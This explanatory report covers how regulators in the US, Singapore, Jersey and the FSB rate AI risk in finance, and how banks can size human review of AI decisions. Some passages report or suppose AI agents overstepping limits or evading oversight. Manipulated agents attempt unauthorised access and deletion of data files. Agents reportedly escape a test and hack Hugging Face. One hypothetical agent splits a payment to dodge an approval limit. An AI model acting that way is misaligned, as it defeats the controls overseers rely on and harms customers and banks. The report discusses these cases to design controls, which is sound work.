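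Examiners can ask questions more freely than they can demand changes. The usual formal way to demand a change is a "matter requiring attention", a finding that a bank has to address. Under standards that the OCC and FDIC introduced on 2 November, examiners can issue one only for an actual violation of banking or related law, or for an imprudent practice that creates enough financial risk. They do not have to wait for a loss, but a departure from the framework is not sufficient grounds by itself.

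Suppose examiners find that a bank's reviewer approves a closed alert every ten seconds. At that speed she could finish all 8,830 in about 25 hours, and she can hardly have read them. The examiners can tell the bank they are concerned, but to issue a matter requiring attention, they would have to find a violation or show that the practice was risky enough. This is difficult when wrong closures are rare and nobody has found them yet. If the errors come to light years later, the bank may already have broken the law by failing to report suspicious transactions, as Bank of America did.

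The OCC calls the framework a living document and has a reasonable case for keeping it flexible. A detailed rule about today's LLMs could soon require banks to test for problems that no longer exist while missing new ones. The OCC can be flexible about methods and still expect firm evidence that human review works. Whatever model a bank uses, an examiner can ask how many known errors the bank's reviewers catch, how long they spend on each case and what happens when they disagree with the AI.

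Banks could answer some of these questions with the records of approvals and interventions that Crowell & Moring advises them to keep. Timestamps can show that a review took only ten seconds, and a record of overruled recommendations shows that reviewers have some authority. Neither shows the errors that everyone missed, so an examiner could reasonably ask for the results of a test with planted errors before accepting a lower tier.

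## Singapore's guidelines on AI risk management

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, expects financial firms to rate their own AI, whereas the OCC does not expect American banks to do so under its framework. MAS issued its guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, so a bank that replaced its credit-scoring model with an LLM would still be covered.

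### From the draft to the final guidelines

MAS consulted on draft guidelines from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for Asian securities markets, said it strongly supported MAS's aim of promoting responsible AI adoption while protecting consumers and financial stability. Respondents generally supported an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026).

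The final guidelines take effect in two phases. From 7 October 2027, firms should have board oversight of AI and a way to identify their AI tools and rate how material the risks are. According to *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026), a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, firms have until 7 October 2028 to complete the second phase, which covers human oversight, testing, fairness, staff skills and the management of outside suppliers.

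Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* describes a single 12-month transition in the draft, so firms have gained a year to put human oversight in place. Rating tools first makes sense, because a bank can't match review to materiality until it has done so. But a bank could rate its credit tool as highly material in October 2027, and MAS wouldn't expect suitable human review for another year. A bank that already knows an error would be serious has little reason to wait.

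MAS also seems to have changed the test for when a firm needs only basic policies. According to Mondaq, the draft test was whether the firm used AI as an integrated part of its business. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that under the final guidelines, basic policies are enough if poor AI performance is unlikely to materially harm the firm, its customers or other stakeholders.

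The new test is better because occasional use can still be costly. A small fund manager might ask a chatbot once a quarter to value an unlisted company in which the fund holds S$20 million of shares. AI is hardly integrated into the business, but a 10% error in the valuation would misstate the fund's assets by S$2 million.

### Impact, complexity and reliance

MAS set out three dimensions of materiality in a December 2024 information paper, after reviewing how selected banks managed AI. Mondaq's *Managing Artificial Intelligence* summarises them as the complexity of the model or system, the bank's reliance on it, and its impact on customers, the bank and other stakeholders. The 2025 draft made these three the minimum for any assessment, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*.

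Reliance here describes how much a bank's process depends on the AI, not whether an individual accepts its output. It covers both the AI's autonomy and people's part in the process. Suppose a bank uses an LLM to answer questions about the penalty for withdrawing a fixed deposit early. The LLM can reply to customers directly, or suggest answers to a call-centre employee who decides what to say. The impact of a wrong answer and the complexity of the model are the same either way, but the bank relies on the AI less when the employee decides.

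This is true only if the employee checks the suggestions. If she has 20 seconds per customer and sends 98% of them unchanged, the bank relies on the LLM almost as much as if it answered customers directly. A bank could therefore base its rating for reliance on how often staff correct the suggestions and how many planted errors they catch, rather than on whether the process includes a human reviewer.

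### Whether complexity is a good guide to risk

Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), a consultancy's guide to the draft, associates complexity with opaque models and data problems. Complexity is the most debatable of the three dimensions because a simple system can do great harm, as in the hypothetical case of the payment agent that followed a single rule and lost $2.7 million.

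Including complexity can also distort a rating. Suppose a bank scores each dimension from 1 to 3 and adds up the scores. A simple statistical scorecard that refuses loans automatically gets 3 for impact, 1 for complexity and 3 for reliance, for a total of 7. An LLM that drafts recommendations for a loan officer gets 3 for impact, 3 for complexity and 2 for reliance, for a total of 8. The bank would then put more controls on the LLM, whose output a person checks, than on the scorecard, which refuses customers without review. If the bank left out complexity, the scorecard would rank higher, by 6 to 5.

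The best argument for including complexity is that it affects how likely an error is and how hard it is to find. A loan officer can read a ten-factor scorecard in a minute and notice that it has counted a bonus as regular salary. Finding the same mistake in an LLM's reasoning could take much longer. Complexity therefore helps in deciding how to test a system and how long a proper check takes, but it is little help in estimating how much harm an error would do. Under American guidance, a model's complexity is part of its inherent risk, while materiality is based on exposure and purpose.

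Complexity alone does not determine how much risk management the final guidelines require. The Straits Times reports that summarising internal meeting notes needs only basic policies, although the LLMs that do it are among the most complex systems a bank uses. It lists the consequences of poor performance and the AI's autonomy as factors in the risk assessment, which correspond to impact and part of reliance. The newspaper gives these as examples, so its account doesn't establish whether complexity remains a separate dimension.

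### Inherent and residual risk

The draft asked firms to assess both inherent risk, which is the risk before any controls, and residual risk, which is what remains after them. The American use of "inherent" is different and concerns how easily a model could be wrong.

Suppose a bank uses AI to decide on 4,000 personal loans a year. The AI wrongly approves 80 of them, and each costs the bank an average of S$15,000, so the inherent risk is S$1.2 million a year. An automatic comparison with payslips catches half of the errors, which leaves S$600,000. If loan officers then catch 30% of the rest, the residual risk is S$420,000.

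If the bank's board will accept losses of up to S$500,000, the system passes. But if the officers catch only 10% in a test, the residual risk is S$540,000 and the system fails. The decision to use the system therefore depends on a detection rate that few banks have measured. The bank also has to avoid counting the officers' review twice, because human involvement may already have lowered the reliance rating.

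A residual figure alone doesn't show how much it depends on the controls. If the bank cuts its team of loan officers, a manager who sees only "S$420,000, within limits" may not realise that the figure was calculated for a full team. Recording the inherent S$1.2 million next to it makes this harder to overlook.

The calculation also leaves out customers whom the AI wrongly refuses. These refusals cost the bank very little, so it could meet its loss limit by refusing more people. MAS's definition of impact includes customers as well as the bank, so a lender should set a separate limit on the number of people wrongly refused.

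MAS has said that if a firm cannot bring the risk from an outside supplier's AI within its limits, it should consider restricting, suspending or replacing the service. The firm remains accountable for the results in the meantime. Lianhe Zaobao reports that firms should also get sufficient assurances from suppliers and use other controls where those assurances fall short. Human review of the output is one such control.

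### Three uses of AI

The table gives illustrative ratings for common uses on the three dimensions. MAS examples reported by The Straits Times support the table's treatment of meeting notes and credit decisions. Its treatment of investment recommendations is inferred from what MAS expects for activities with a high impact on customers.

| Use | Impact | Complexity | Reliance | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
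| Summarising internal meeting notes | Low | High | Low | Basic policies |
| Drafting an investment recommendation | High | High | Medium if an adviser checks it properly | Robust controls, including an adviser's own assessment |
| Deciding whether to grant a loan | High | Varies | High if automated | Stringent scrutiny and robust controls |

The basic policies MAS has in mind include restrictions on entering confidential or client information into an AI tool. These restrictions prevent leaks but don't address wrong output, so a firm can comply without anyone reviewing its AI meeting summaries. For most meetings this is reasonable, because the people who attended will either notice a serious mistake or never need the notes.

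The rating should change if the notes become the basis for a decision. The same is true of marketing materials, another of MAS's examples of a use that needs only basic policies. Suppose an AI-designed leaflet offers 4.5% on a savings account that pays 3.5%, and 5,000 customers each deposit S$20,000 for a year. Honouring the leaflet would cost the bank S$1 million. Under MAS's test of material harm, the bank could leave the layout and pictures to basic policies, but someone should check the interest rate before the leaflet goes out.

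An investment recommendation needs more review because a customer may act on it and be unable to undo the result. Suppose a 68-year-old customer has S$300,000 in savings, and an LLM drafts advice to put S$250,000 into a product that she cannot sell for five years. The draft explains the product accurately but does not mention that she told her adviser she will need S$100,000 next year to help her daughter buy a flat.

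An adviser who checks every sentence against the product documents will find no mistake. She would catch the omission if she wrote down the customer's needs and limits before opening the draft, which might take ten minutes. But she would probably still miss it if she took those needs from an AI summary of the customer meeting that also left out the flat. This is another reason to rate a summary together with any recommendation that depends on it.

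MAS wants firms to pay greater attention to bias in credit decisions and insurance underwriting that could unfairly deny people a product. Like the AI Act and the OCC's tiers, this example applies to the activity as a whole, so the bank still has to decide how much review each loan gets.

### What human oversight has to deal with

MAS expects firms to apply controls in proportion to risk throughout an AI system's life, including human oversight, testing, monitoring and change management. The Straits Times describes the expectation for 2028 as strict human control, with enough skilled staff to exercise it. Putting staffing and oversight in the same phase is sensible, because a bank can't review more decisions than its staff have time for.

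Automation bias and decision fatigue could both undermine this oversight. Automation bias can affect the first file of the day. Decision fatigue, the decline in the quality of people's decisions after they have made many, should get worse as the day goes on. The Straits Times, The Business Times and Lianhe Zaobao do not mention either problem in their accounts of the final guidelines, but firms will have to deal with both for their human oversight to work.

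Fatigue and automation bias need different remedies. Shorter shifts and smaller caseloads may help tired reviewers, but they won't stop a rested reviewer from following a wrong recommendation. Having reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's answer should reduce automation bias, but it also makes each case more tiring.

A bank could plant errors in files to test whether its reviewers suffer from fatigue or automation bias. To test for fatigue, it could put 100 errors into files that reviewers see in their first hour and 100 into files they see in their last. If they catch 60 early and 40 late, fatigue is a likely cause, because a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. To measure automation bias, the bank could show some reviewers the same files without the AI's recommendation. If those reviewers catch 80% of the errors and reviewers who see the recommendation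 catch 50%, the recommendation is probably misleading them.

MAS also expects firms to keep an inventory of their AI, listing each system's approved uses and the people accountable for it. A bank can then spot an unapproved use without judging whether the output was accurate, as with the OCC's pillar on purpose.

### How DBS applies the scheme

Firms can get more detail from a toolkit that MAS released on 20 March 2026. It came out of Project MindForge, an MAS-led initiative with a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms. The Business Times' *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* (2026) reports that the toolkit contains a 26-page handbook for executives, a 173-page operational handbook and 23 pages of case studies. According to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, the operational handbook follows the structure of the proposed guidelines.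 The handbook appeared nearly seven months before the final guidelines, so firms should check its advice against the later text.

One case study covers DBS, a Singaporean bank. DBS reviews the legal, security and ethical problems that each proposed use of AI could raise, and the controls on its deployment. It also rates how material each use is. Accountability extends up to senior management and the board. DBS tracks every model throughout its life in a central repository.

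DBS's example is CodeBuddy, an AI assistant that helps the bank's programmers write code. Its safeguards include human oversight, strict data controls and a gradual introduction. A gradual introduction helps because it limits the number of errors the bank has to study at first. If one accepted suggestion in 2,000 created a security flaw and each programmer accepted 20 suggestions a day, 50 programmers would introduce one flaw every two days, few enough for the bank to study each one, while 5,000 programmers would introduce 50 a day.

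Code is also easier to check than a credit memo, because a programmer can run it to see whether it works. But a test finds only the faults it covers. By MAS's harm criterion, code that formats an internal report matters much less than code that releases payments, even if the same assistant wrote both.

Some of DBS's other AI tools look more material. The Business Times' *新加坡金融管理局 (金管局) 携手金融业者为人工智能代理制定安全保障措施* (2026) describes models and agents that detect fraud, draft suspicious transaction reports and classify corporate customers by money-laundering risk.

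Sorting customers may deserve the closest review of these, because a mistake can affect everything the bank later does with the customer. Suppose a bank has 20,000 corporate customers, and its AI wrongly rates 1% of them as low-risk. If each of those 200 companies triggers two alerts a year, 400 alerts a year will get less attention than they should. Correcting a customer's category prevents several later errors, whereas correcting a closed alert usually prevents only one. A bank would miss this if it measured impact by the immediate result of each output, because changing a category moves no money.

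### Escalating an AI agent's actions to a person

When an AI agent can make payments by itself, a person who reviews the log the next morning may be too late to stop a mistaken one. On 3 July 2026, MAS and a group of financial and technology firms, including OCBC, Visa and Mastercard, published a white paper titled *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). It proposes checkpoints that verify and record an agent's intended actions before the agent carries them out. Members of the group have applied the framework to payments, treasury operations and dealings with customers.

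The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work* lists some of the questions considered at the checkpoints, including whether the bank recognises and has registered the agent, and which controls apply to the proposed action. The framework also covers how a bank can authorise an action or escalate it to a person.

Suppose that at 2 a.m. an agent proposes paying S$80,000 to a new supplier. The system confirms that the agent is registered and looks up the rules for payments. One rule requires a person to approve any payment above S$50,000 to a new recipient, so the system holds the payment until morning. The reviewer should see the invoice and the rule that stopped the payment, not just the agent's explanation of why the payment is fine.

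A rule applied to each payment separately would not have stopped the fraudster who sent 300 invoices for $9,000 each, so the bank also needs a limit on total payments, as with the invoice agent.

The number of escalations also has to match the reviewers' capacity. If an agent proposes 2,000 payments a day and each check takes five minutes, escalating 3% of them creates five hours of review a day. Escalating 20% creates 33 hours, more than four full-time reviewers can do in a day.

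In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues that human review should depend on the risk. He would keep human judgement for cases such as suspected fraud, rejected loans and large transfers to new recipients, and let AI agents assemble documents within tight permissions. He cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. If a bank sent only a fifth of those cases to a person, at the same cost per case, it would cut its total variable costs by 56% to 60%.

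A saving that large gives a bank a strong reason to decide that most cases are low-risk. Pan also works for a technology supplier, and suppliers benefit when banks automate more. But he asks for evidence that each checkpoint catches material problems or changes what the agent does, which is a fair test for both too much review and too little. If reviewers approve 999 of every 1,000 escalated payments, the rules may be escalating too many good payments, or the reviewers may not be reading them. The bank can find out which by planting a few bad payments among them.

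Pan also warns that agents act much faster than people change the rules. A limit of S$50,000 that worked for one supplier in Singapore may not work once the agent pays hundreds of suppliers in ten countries. SAFR is an industry proposal, and its developers plan further versions. MAS intends to consult in 2027 on what extra guidance firms need for AI agents, so banks that deploy them before then will have to set their own escalation rules.

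## Jersey's materiality ladder and the Financial Stability Board's practices

In July 2026 the Jersey Financial Services Commission (JFSC) published a one-page "materiality ladder" that firms can use to rate their AI, with three levels and eight factors. The JFSC is the financial regulator of Jersey, a Channel Island with a large industry in trusts, funds and private banking. In October the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally, issued 12 practices for responsible use of AI. They give less detail than the ladder on ratings but more on when an AI agent should stop and ask a person.

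### The three levels of the ladder

The ladder is an appendix to the Jersey Financial Services Commission's *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey’s financial services sector* (2026), which creates no new requirements. The table shortens the ladder's factors.

| Factor | Low impact | Medium impact | Higher impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer impact | None or indirect | Indirect but real, or direct with meaningful human review | Direct, significant or hard to remedy |
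| Regulatory reporting | None | Helps with drafting or analysis, but a person reviews the final report | Affects submissions or disclosures |
| Financial crime | None or peripheral | Supports detection, triage or monitoring | Used in sanctions work, transaction monitoring or investigations |
| Data | Public or not very sensitive | Confidential, or some personal data | Highly confidential, or personal data on a large scale |
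| Autonomy | None | Supports a decision | High, with little human intervention in real time |
| Complexity | Low | Moderate | High, opaque or adaptive |
| Reversibility | Easy to correct | Correctable with some effort | Hard to unwind quickly |
| Third parties | Limited reliance | Material reliance on a supplier | Critical reliance on a supplier |

At the low level, a firm records the tool in its AI register, names an owner, does basic checks on the supplier and the data, gives users guidance, tests the tool before use and reviews it periodically. The medium level adds formal approval, a documented risk assessment, structured testing, defined human oversight, documented limits on use and a route for escalating incidents. At the higher level, the firm also needs senior approval, independent validation or challenge, closer monitoring and a manual fallback or override.

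Most of these measures govern the tool rather than the checking of each output. The JFSC does define human oversight as a range, from periodic checks of low-risk outputs to mandatory approval before anyone acts. But approval is weak protection if the approver reads only the output, so a firm should usually have reviewers also check higher-impact outputs against their sources.

The JFSC gives no rule for a use whose factors fall at different levels, and says the ladder is neither a checklist nor a taxonomy. An LLM that summarises public economic news for staff, for example, is low on every factor except complexity. If the highest factor sets the rating, nearly every use of an LLM becomes higher impact. If the firm averages the factors, a sanctions tool could drop to medium because it uses public data and its supplier is easy to replace. A better rule is to take the highest rating among the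 factors that describe harm (customers, reporting, financial crime, data and reversibility). Autonomy, complexity and reliance on suppliers are better used to guide testing, as complexity is in Singapore's scheme.

Even a single factor can be ambiguous. An LLM that recommends closing money-laundering alerts supports triage, which is rated medium, but it is also used in transaction monitoring, which is rated higher. A firm that wants fewer controls will choose medium. But analysts rarely look again at a closed alert, so a wrong closure is unlikely to be reversed, which is a good reason to choose the higher rating.

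### The AI-drafted regulatory report

The guidance includes five scenarios but does not place them on the ladder. In one, a firm uses generative AI to organise and draft the narrative sections of a report to a regulator. The figures and facts come from approved internal data, and the AI doesn't create any figures or unsupported claims.

This use fits the medium level as long as someone reviews the report before the firm submits it. The AI helps with drafting, the data are probably confidential, and the firm can correct a mistake by resubmitting, with some effort and embarrassment. Without the review, the use would have a higher impact because the AI's text would go straight into a submission.

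The JFSC says this use of AI may be appropriate if staff work with an approved tool, keep sensitive data out of unapproved ones, verify the output against source data and learn to spot fabricated content. The conditions also require the firm to record the reviewer's sign-off and match its quality assurance to the importance of the submission.

Checking the draft against source data is the most important of these for accuracy. Using approved data makes invented figures less likely, but an LLM can still copy a number wrongly or attach it to the wrong year. Software can flag any number in the draft that does not appear in the approved data. The reviewer then has to check that each number describes what the sentence claims, which takes an hour for a report with 60 figures at one minute each.

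The reviewer also has to check for omissions, because the firm is responsible for the report's completeness as well as its accuracy. Suppose a trust company must periodically review the files of its 1,000 customers, and overdue reviews have risen from 40 to 130 in a year. The AI writes, "At year end, 130 reviews were overdue, and the firm continues to make progress." The figure is correct, but the regulator would not learn that the backlog has more than tripled. A reviewer who compares the draft with the data line by line could approve that sentence. She would probably notice the omission if she first spent half an hour with the data, listing what the regulator needs to know.

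In another scenario, a supplier's AI service for reading new customers' documents breaks down, and the firm keeps accepting customers as usual without the warnings the tool would have raised. Staff may make an omission error by treating the lack of a warning as a sign that a file is clean. The JFSC suggests pausing, limiting or manually reviewing applications during an outage. A simple addition would be to mark each file "not checked", so that it looks different from one that passed.

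In a third scenario, a fraud model works well until fraud patterns change, and the firm notices the model's decline only after a serious incident. The suggested controls include tracking missed frauds and increasing human review when performance drops. Staff who have come to trust the model are unlikely to check more on their own, so the firm should set the threshold for extra review in advance. The two remaining scenarios concern a lending model that may be biased and an onboarding tool that the firm tests against known warning signs.

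### When human checks lower the rating

The JFSC's definition of materiality covers the scale and value of decisions, whether the firm can reverse them, and how strong the human checks are. On the ladder, human involvement can lower the rating on three of the eight factors: customer impact, regulatory reporting and autonomy. But the JFSC also wants oversight to match the risk and impact of the use. A firm can therefore count the same check twice, as with the OCC's tiers. It can lower a tool's rating because people check it, then use that rating to justify a weaker check.

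Suppose an LLM recommends whether to grant each of 2,000 loans a year, and 60 of its recommendations are seriously wrong. Without human review, this would be a higher-impact use, because a wrong refusal directly affects the applicant and may be hard to put right. The lender has an officer approve every recommendation, so it rates the tool medium. When it then has to define human oversight for the tool, it lists the officer's existing approval.

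In a year, the officers change five of the 2,000 recommendations. Even if all five changes are right, the officers have caught only 8% of the errors and missed 55, so the medium rating is too low.

The ladder requires "meaningful" human review, so the lender has arguably misapplied it if its officers approve almost everything. But the lender has no easy way to know whether its review is meaningful. The JFSC doesn't define the term, and although the medium level includes testing the tool, no level includes testing the reviewers.

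An LLM that grants loans by itself is more dangerous than one whose work a good officer checks, so ignoring human checks altogether would be a mistake. The difficulty comes from using one rating to decide both how much checking the tool requires and whether the risk that remains after checking is acceptable. The officers' work is relevant only to the second decision. Singapore's draft guidelines made this distinction by separating inherent risk from residual risk.

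As with the OCC's tiers, the lender should therefore first rate the use as if no one checked the tool's output. It should relax the controls only if its officers pass a test with planted errors, and repeat the test after any model upgrade. The lender can make the initial rating even before launch, when there is no record of the officers' performance. That rating would put this tool at the higher level, which includes independent validation or challenge.

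The drawback of rating every tool as if it were unchecked is that more tools will get the higher rating. If 25 of a firm's 40 AI tools need senior approval, the senior managers may start approving them without reading. The firm can limit this by taking into account, when it rates a tool, restrictions that don't depend on anyone's attention. For example, an LLM that can only send customers one of 30 prewritten answers about opening hours is low impact even if nobody reads what it sends.

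### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) appeared in draft on 10 June and in final form on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the practices are voluntary. Four concern how a firm governs AI as a whole, and eight how it manages AI applications throughout their use. Firms can adapt them to their size and complexity. The law firm Skadden, analysing the draft in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), expected the practices to influence supervisors, so they may still have practical force.

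In the draft, the FSB separates materiality from risk. Materiality is how important an AI application is to a firm's viability, critical operations and ability to meet key legal duties. Risk covers the attributes that could harm the firm or its customers. An application can be risky without being material. For example, an agent that renames files on a shared drive is unimportant to a bank, but it could do great damage if it can open and delete 50,000 customers' records. DIGIT describes a life insurer's tests in which people could manipulate AI agents into trying to access systems without authorisation, and one agent tried to delete data files.

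The draft's definition of materiality does not depend on who checks the output, so it avoids some of the circularity in Jersey's ladder. Firms consider human oversight when they assess risk, which the FSB wants them to do both before and after controls. A firm can still make a mistake if it uses the after-controls assessment to decide how much oversight it needs.

InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek report on the final version, confirms that the intensity of human oversight should depend on an application's materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. More autonomy leaves people less time to intervene. A more complex system has more places where an error can start, so a reviewer may need to check several steps as well as the result.

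It is harder to say how review should depend on explainability, the extent to which people can understand how a system turns inputs into outputs. When a system is hard to explain, the draft suggests, among other measures, closer human scrutiny of its outputs. This works if the reviewer can check an output without knowing how the AI produced it. For example, she can compare a net debt figure from an LLM with the accounts. But if a model gives a payment a fraud score of 0.83 without any reasons, she can check it only by investigating the payment herself, and scrutinising the score more closely will not help. In the draft, the FSB accepts that a firm may have to choose a more explainable system, even one that performs worse, if it can't control the risk in other ways.

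Under the FSB's draft, effective oversight also requires people with the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Incentive is an important addition to the American lists of expertise, standing and capacity. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, bankers had the authority to reject a discriminatory recommendation but earned nothing for being fair. To prevent automation bias, the FSB recommends rewarding people for the quality of their oversight decisions. A bank that pays or promotes reviewers for the number of files they close rewards quantity instead.

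Customers can provide another check if they have a way to contest decisions, which the draft lists as a form of oversight. Appeals can reveal applications that the bank wrongly refused, but they are unlikely to reveal alerts it wrongly closed, because a money launderer has no reason to complain.

### Approval triggers for AI agents

The final version is stricter about AI agents than the draft. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The FSB cited feedback on the draft and firms' growing interest in agents. In a survey cited by Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), 52% of financial-sector respondents reported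 using agents, although more than half of those were still running pilots. CNA also reports that policymakers are alarmed by incidents such as one in July, when OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

The draft gives several examples of triggers. A firm could require approval, or authorisation by two people, for transactions above a certain value. It could also require approval when an agent takes a high-risk step or exceeds the scope that people set for it, and increase oversight when performance gets worse. The table applies these ideas to an agent that pays out customers' withdrawals, and adds a trigger based on a recent change.

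| Trigger | Rule for the withdrawals agent | Problem it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Payment above £25,000 | A single large loss |
| Scope | Opening the file of a customer who hasn't asked for a withdrawal | Misuse of personal data |
| Performance | More than 1% of sampled payments contain an error | A fault introduced by an update |
| Recent change | Customer's bank details changed in the past 30 days | Payment to a fraudster who has taken over the account |

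Risk-based review has to use more than a limit on value. Suppose the agent handles 5,000 withdrawals a month. Of these, 200 exceed £25,000, and two of the 200 are fraudulent, totalling £120,000. Another 50 are smaller but follow a recent change of bank details, and eight of them are fraudulent, totalling £80,000. If each check takes ten minutes and catches every fraud, reviewing the large withdrawals saves about £3,600 per hour, and reviewing the smaller ones that follow a change of details saves £9,600 per hour.

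Both triggers are worth using, but reviewers will probably also catch a larger share of the frauds among payments held for changed details. About one in six of those payments is fraudulent, compared with one in 100 of those held for their value, and people are better at catching errors they see often.

If the agent itself decides whether an action is risky enough to trigger approval, misjudging the risk also removes the safeguard. It is safer for separate software to check each proposed action against the rules and hold any that needs approval. The draft's suggestion of denying agents direct access to payment systems has a similar purpose.

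### Why the FSB dropped "synthetic employees"

The FSB's June draft suggested that firms adapt their human resources processes to treat agents as "synthetic employees", but the final version drops this idea. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), banks should instead understand that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. For example, an agent that has to pay withdrawals quickly but needs approval for payments above £25,000 could split a £60,000 withdrawal into three payments of £20,000. A dishonest employee might do the same, but an honest one would understand what the limit was for. The software that applies the triggers should therefore add up related payments.

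The comparison with employees was partly useful, because employees have their own logins, limited access to systems and a manager who answers for their work. The draft separately recommended individual identifiers and minimal permissions for agents, and a firm can adopt both without thinking of an agent as a colleague.

The comparison is most misleading about trust. A manager can supervise a new employee less closely once she has handled a few hundred files well, because her past work is a good guide to how she will handle similar files. An agent's record is a worse guide. GPT-4 helped BCG's consultants with one task and misled them on another that looked no harder. PYMNTS quotes the FSB's warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. Copies of one agent will also often make the same mistake, which is less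 likely among employees.

The experiment with the "AI employee" ALEX-3 gives slight evidence that the label itself can make some reviewers less careful, but this evidence is too fragile to justify the FSB's change. The unreliability of an agent's track record is a better reason for the change.

A firm that accepts this reasoning can still give an agent more freedom as evidence accumulates, as long as it starts the process again after a significant change. If the withdrawals agent gets a new model, the firm could lower the agent's approval limit from £25,000 to £5,000 and have people check a sample of the smaller payments until the agent has performed well on a few hundred of them.

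## How much review each decision should get: a worked example

Most regulatory schemes in Europe, America, Singapore and Jersey rate a whole AI application, or use case. A firm also has to rate the individual decisions within it, because one application can handle both trivial and serious ones.

Suppose a bank uses an LLM to recommend whether to refund payments that customers dispute. It receives 10,000 disputes in a typical month.

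| Amount of each dispute | Disputes a month | Total in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | 9,000 | £450,000 |
| £5,000 | 990 | £4.95 million |
| £500,000 | 10 | £5 million |

If the bank rates the tool by its typical case, the rating will be low, and the ten disputes that account for nearly half the money will get little checking. If it rates the tool by its worst case, reviewers will spend most of their time on £50 disputes.

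The use-case rating suits choices the bank makes once for the whole tool, such as who approves it and how to test it before launch. The materiality of each decision is a better guide to how closely someone should check a dispute.

### What a check is worth

The value of a check is the loss it can be expected to prevent, minus what it costs:

value = p × d × L − c

Here p is the chance that the AI is wrong, d is the detection rate, L is the loss avoided by catching the error, and c is the cost of the check. In a refund dispute, L is roughly the disputed amount, which the bank loses if it wrongly pays the refund and the customer loses if the bank wrongly refuses it.

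Suppose the AI is wrong in 2% of disputes and a reviewer costs £40 an hour. In a quick check, she spends six minutes comparing the recommendation with the payment record, which costs £4 and catches 60% of errors. In a thorough check, she spends 90 minutes forming her own view from the original documents before she sees the AI's answer, which costs £60 and catches 90%.

| Amount of the dispute | Value of a quick check | Value of a thorough check | Best choice |
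|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | −£3.40 | −£59.10 | Neither |
| £5,000 | £56 | £30 | Quick check |
| £500,000 | £5,996 | £8,940 | Thorough check |

For a £5,000 dispute, the quick check prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.6 × £5,000 = £60. The thorough check prevents £90, but the extra £30 costs another £56 of the reviewer's time. With these numbers, the quick check covers its cost for disputes above about £333, and the thorough check is the better choice above about £9,300.

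Over a month, a quick check of every dispute would cost £40,000 and prevent about £125,000 of losses. A thorough check of every dispute would cost £600,000, nearly three times the £208,000 that the bank and its customers would lose with no checks. If the bank instead matched the check to the amount, it would spend £4,560, about a ninth of the cost of quick checks for every dispute, and prevent more losses, about £149,000.

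These results depend heavily on the quick check's detection rate. If the reviewer comes to trust the AI and her quick check catches only 10% of errors, that check is worth £6 for a £5,000 dispute, and the thorough check, worth £30, becomes the best choice. The thorough check takes the lead once the quick check's detection rate drops below 34%. At 10%, a uniform quick check would also lose money overall, because it would cost £40,000 and prevent only about £21,000 of losses.

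The same calculation can help the analyst with the £4 million credit memo. Suppose the bank would lose £1.6 million on a bad loan after selling the manufacturer's assets, and 2% of such memos wrongly recommend lending. Tracing every figure takes her two hours and catches 70% of these errors, while forming her own view first takes eight hours and catches 90%. The extra six hours cost £240 and reduce the expected loss by £6,400, so she should put the memo aside and start with the accounts.

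### What the rule leaves out

The rule applies to each dispute separately, so no £50 dispute qualifies for review. But if an update makes the LLM misread the refund policy, it could get all 9,000 small disputes wrong, at a cost of £450,000. American bank supervisors recommend assessing models together because one fault can similarly affect several of them. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that a fault can also affect several institutions if they use the same AI.

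The remedy is to check a random sample, even though no single check pays for itself. Suppose the bank thoroughly checks five small disputes a day, for £9,000 a month. If a fault affected every dispute, the bank would almost certainly discover it on the first day, after about £15,000 of wrong decisions. If such a fault would otherwise have run for a month, the sampling pays for itself as long as one occurs at least every four years. A fault that affected one small dispute in 20 would take about five days to find, but it would do only £750 of damage a day. Several people should share the sampling, because a reviewer who misunderstands the refund policy in the same way as the LLM will approve the resulting errors.

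Reviewers also reverse some correct recommendations, as the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment did. If the quick check wrongly reverses 1% of correct £5,000 recommendations, the expected cost is 0.98 × 0.01 × £5,000 = £49, which reduces the check's value from £56 to £7. The bank can avoid most of this cost by requiring a thorough check before anyone reverses the AI's recommendation. About 2% of disputes would need a thorough check, which would add about £1.30 to the average cost of a quick check.

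The error rate is uncertain too, and this matters most for medium-sized decisions. For a £5,000 dispute, the thorough check is better if the AI is wrong more than 3.7% of the time. If the bank checks 100 disputes and finds two errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, so the bank doesn't know which check to use. If it checks 1,000 and finds 20, the range narrows to 1.2% to 3.1%, which supports the quick check. For a £500,000 dispute, the bank hardly needs an estimate, because the thorough check is better even if the AI is wrong only once in 2,700 cases.

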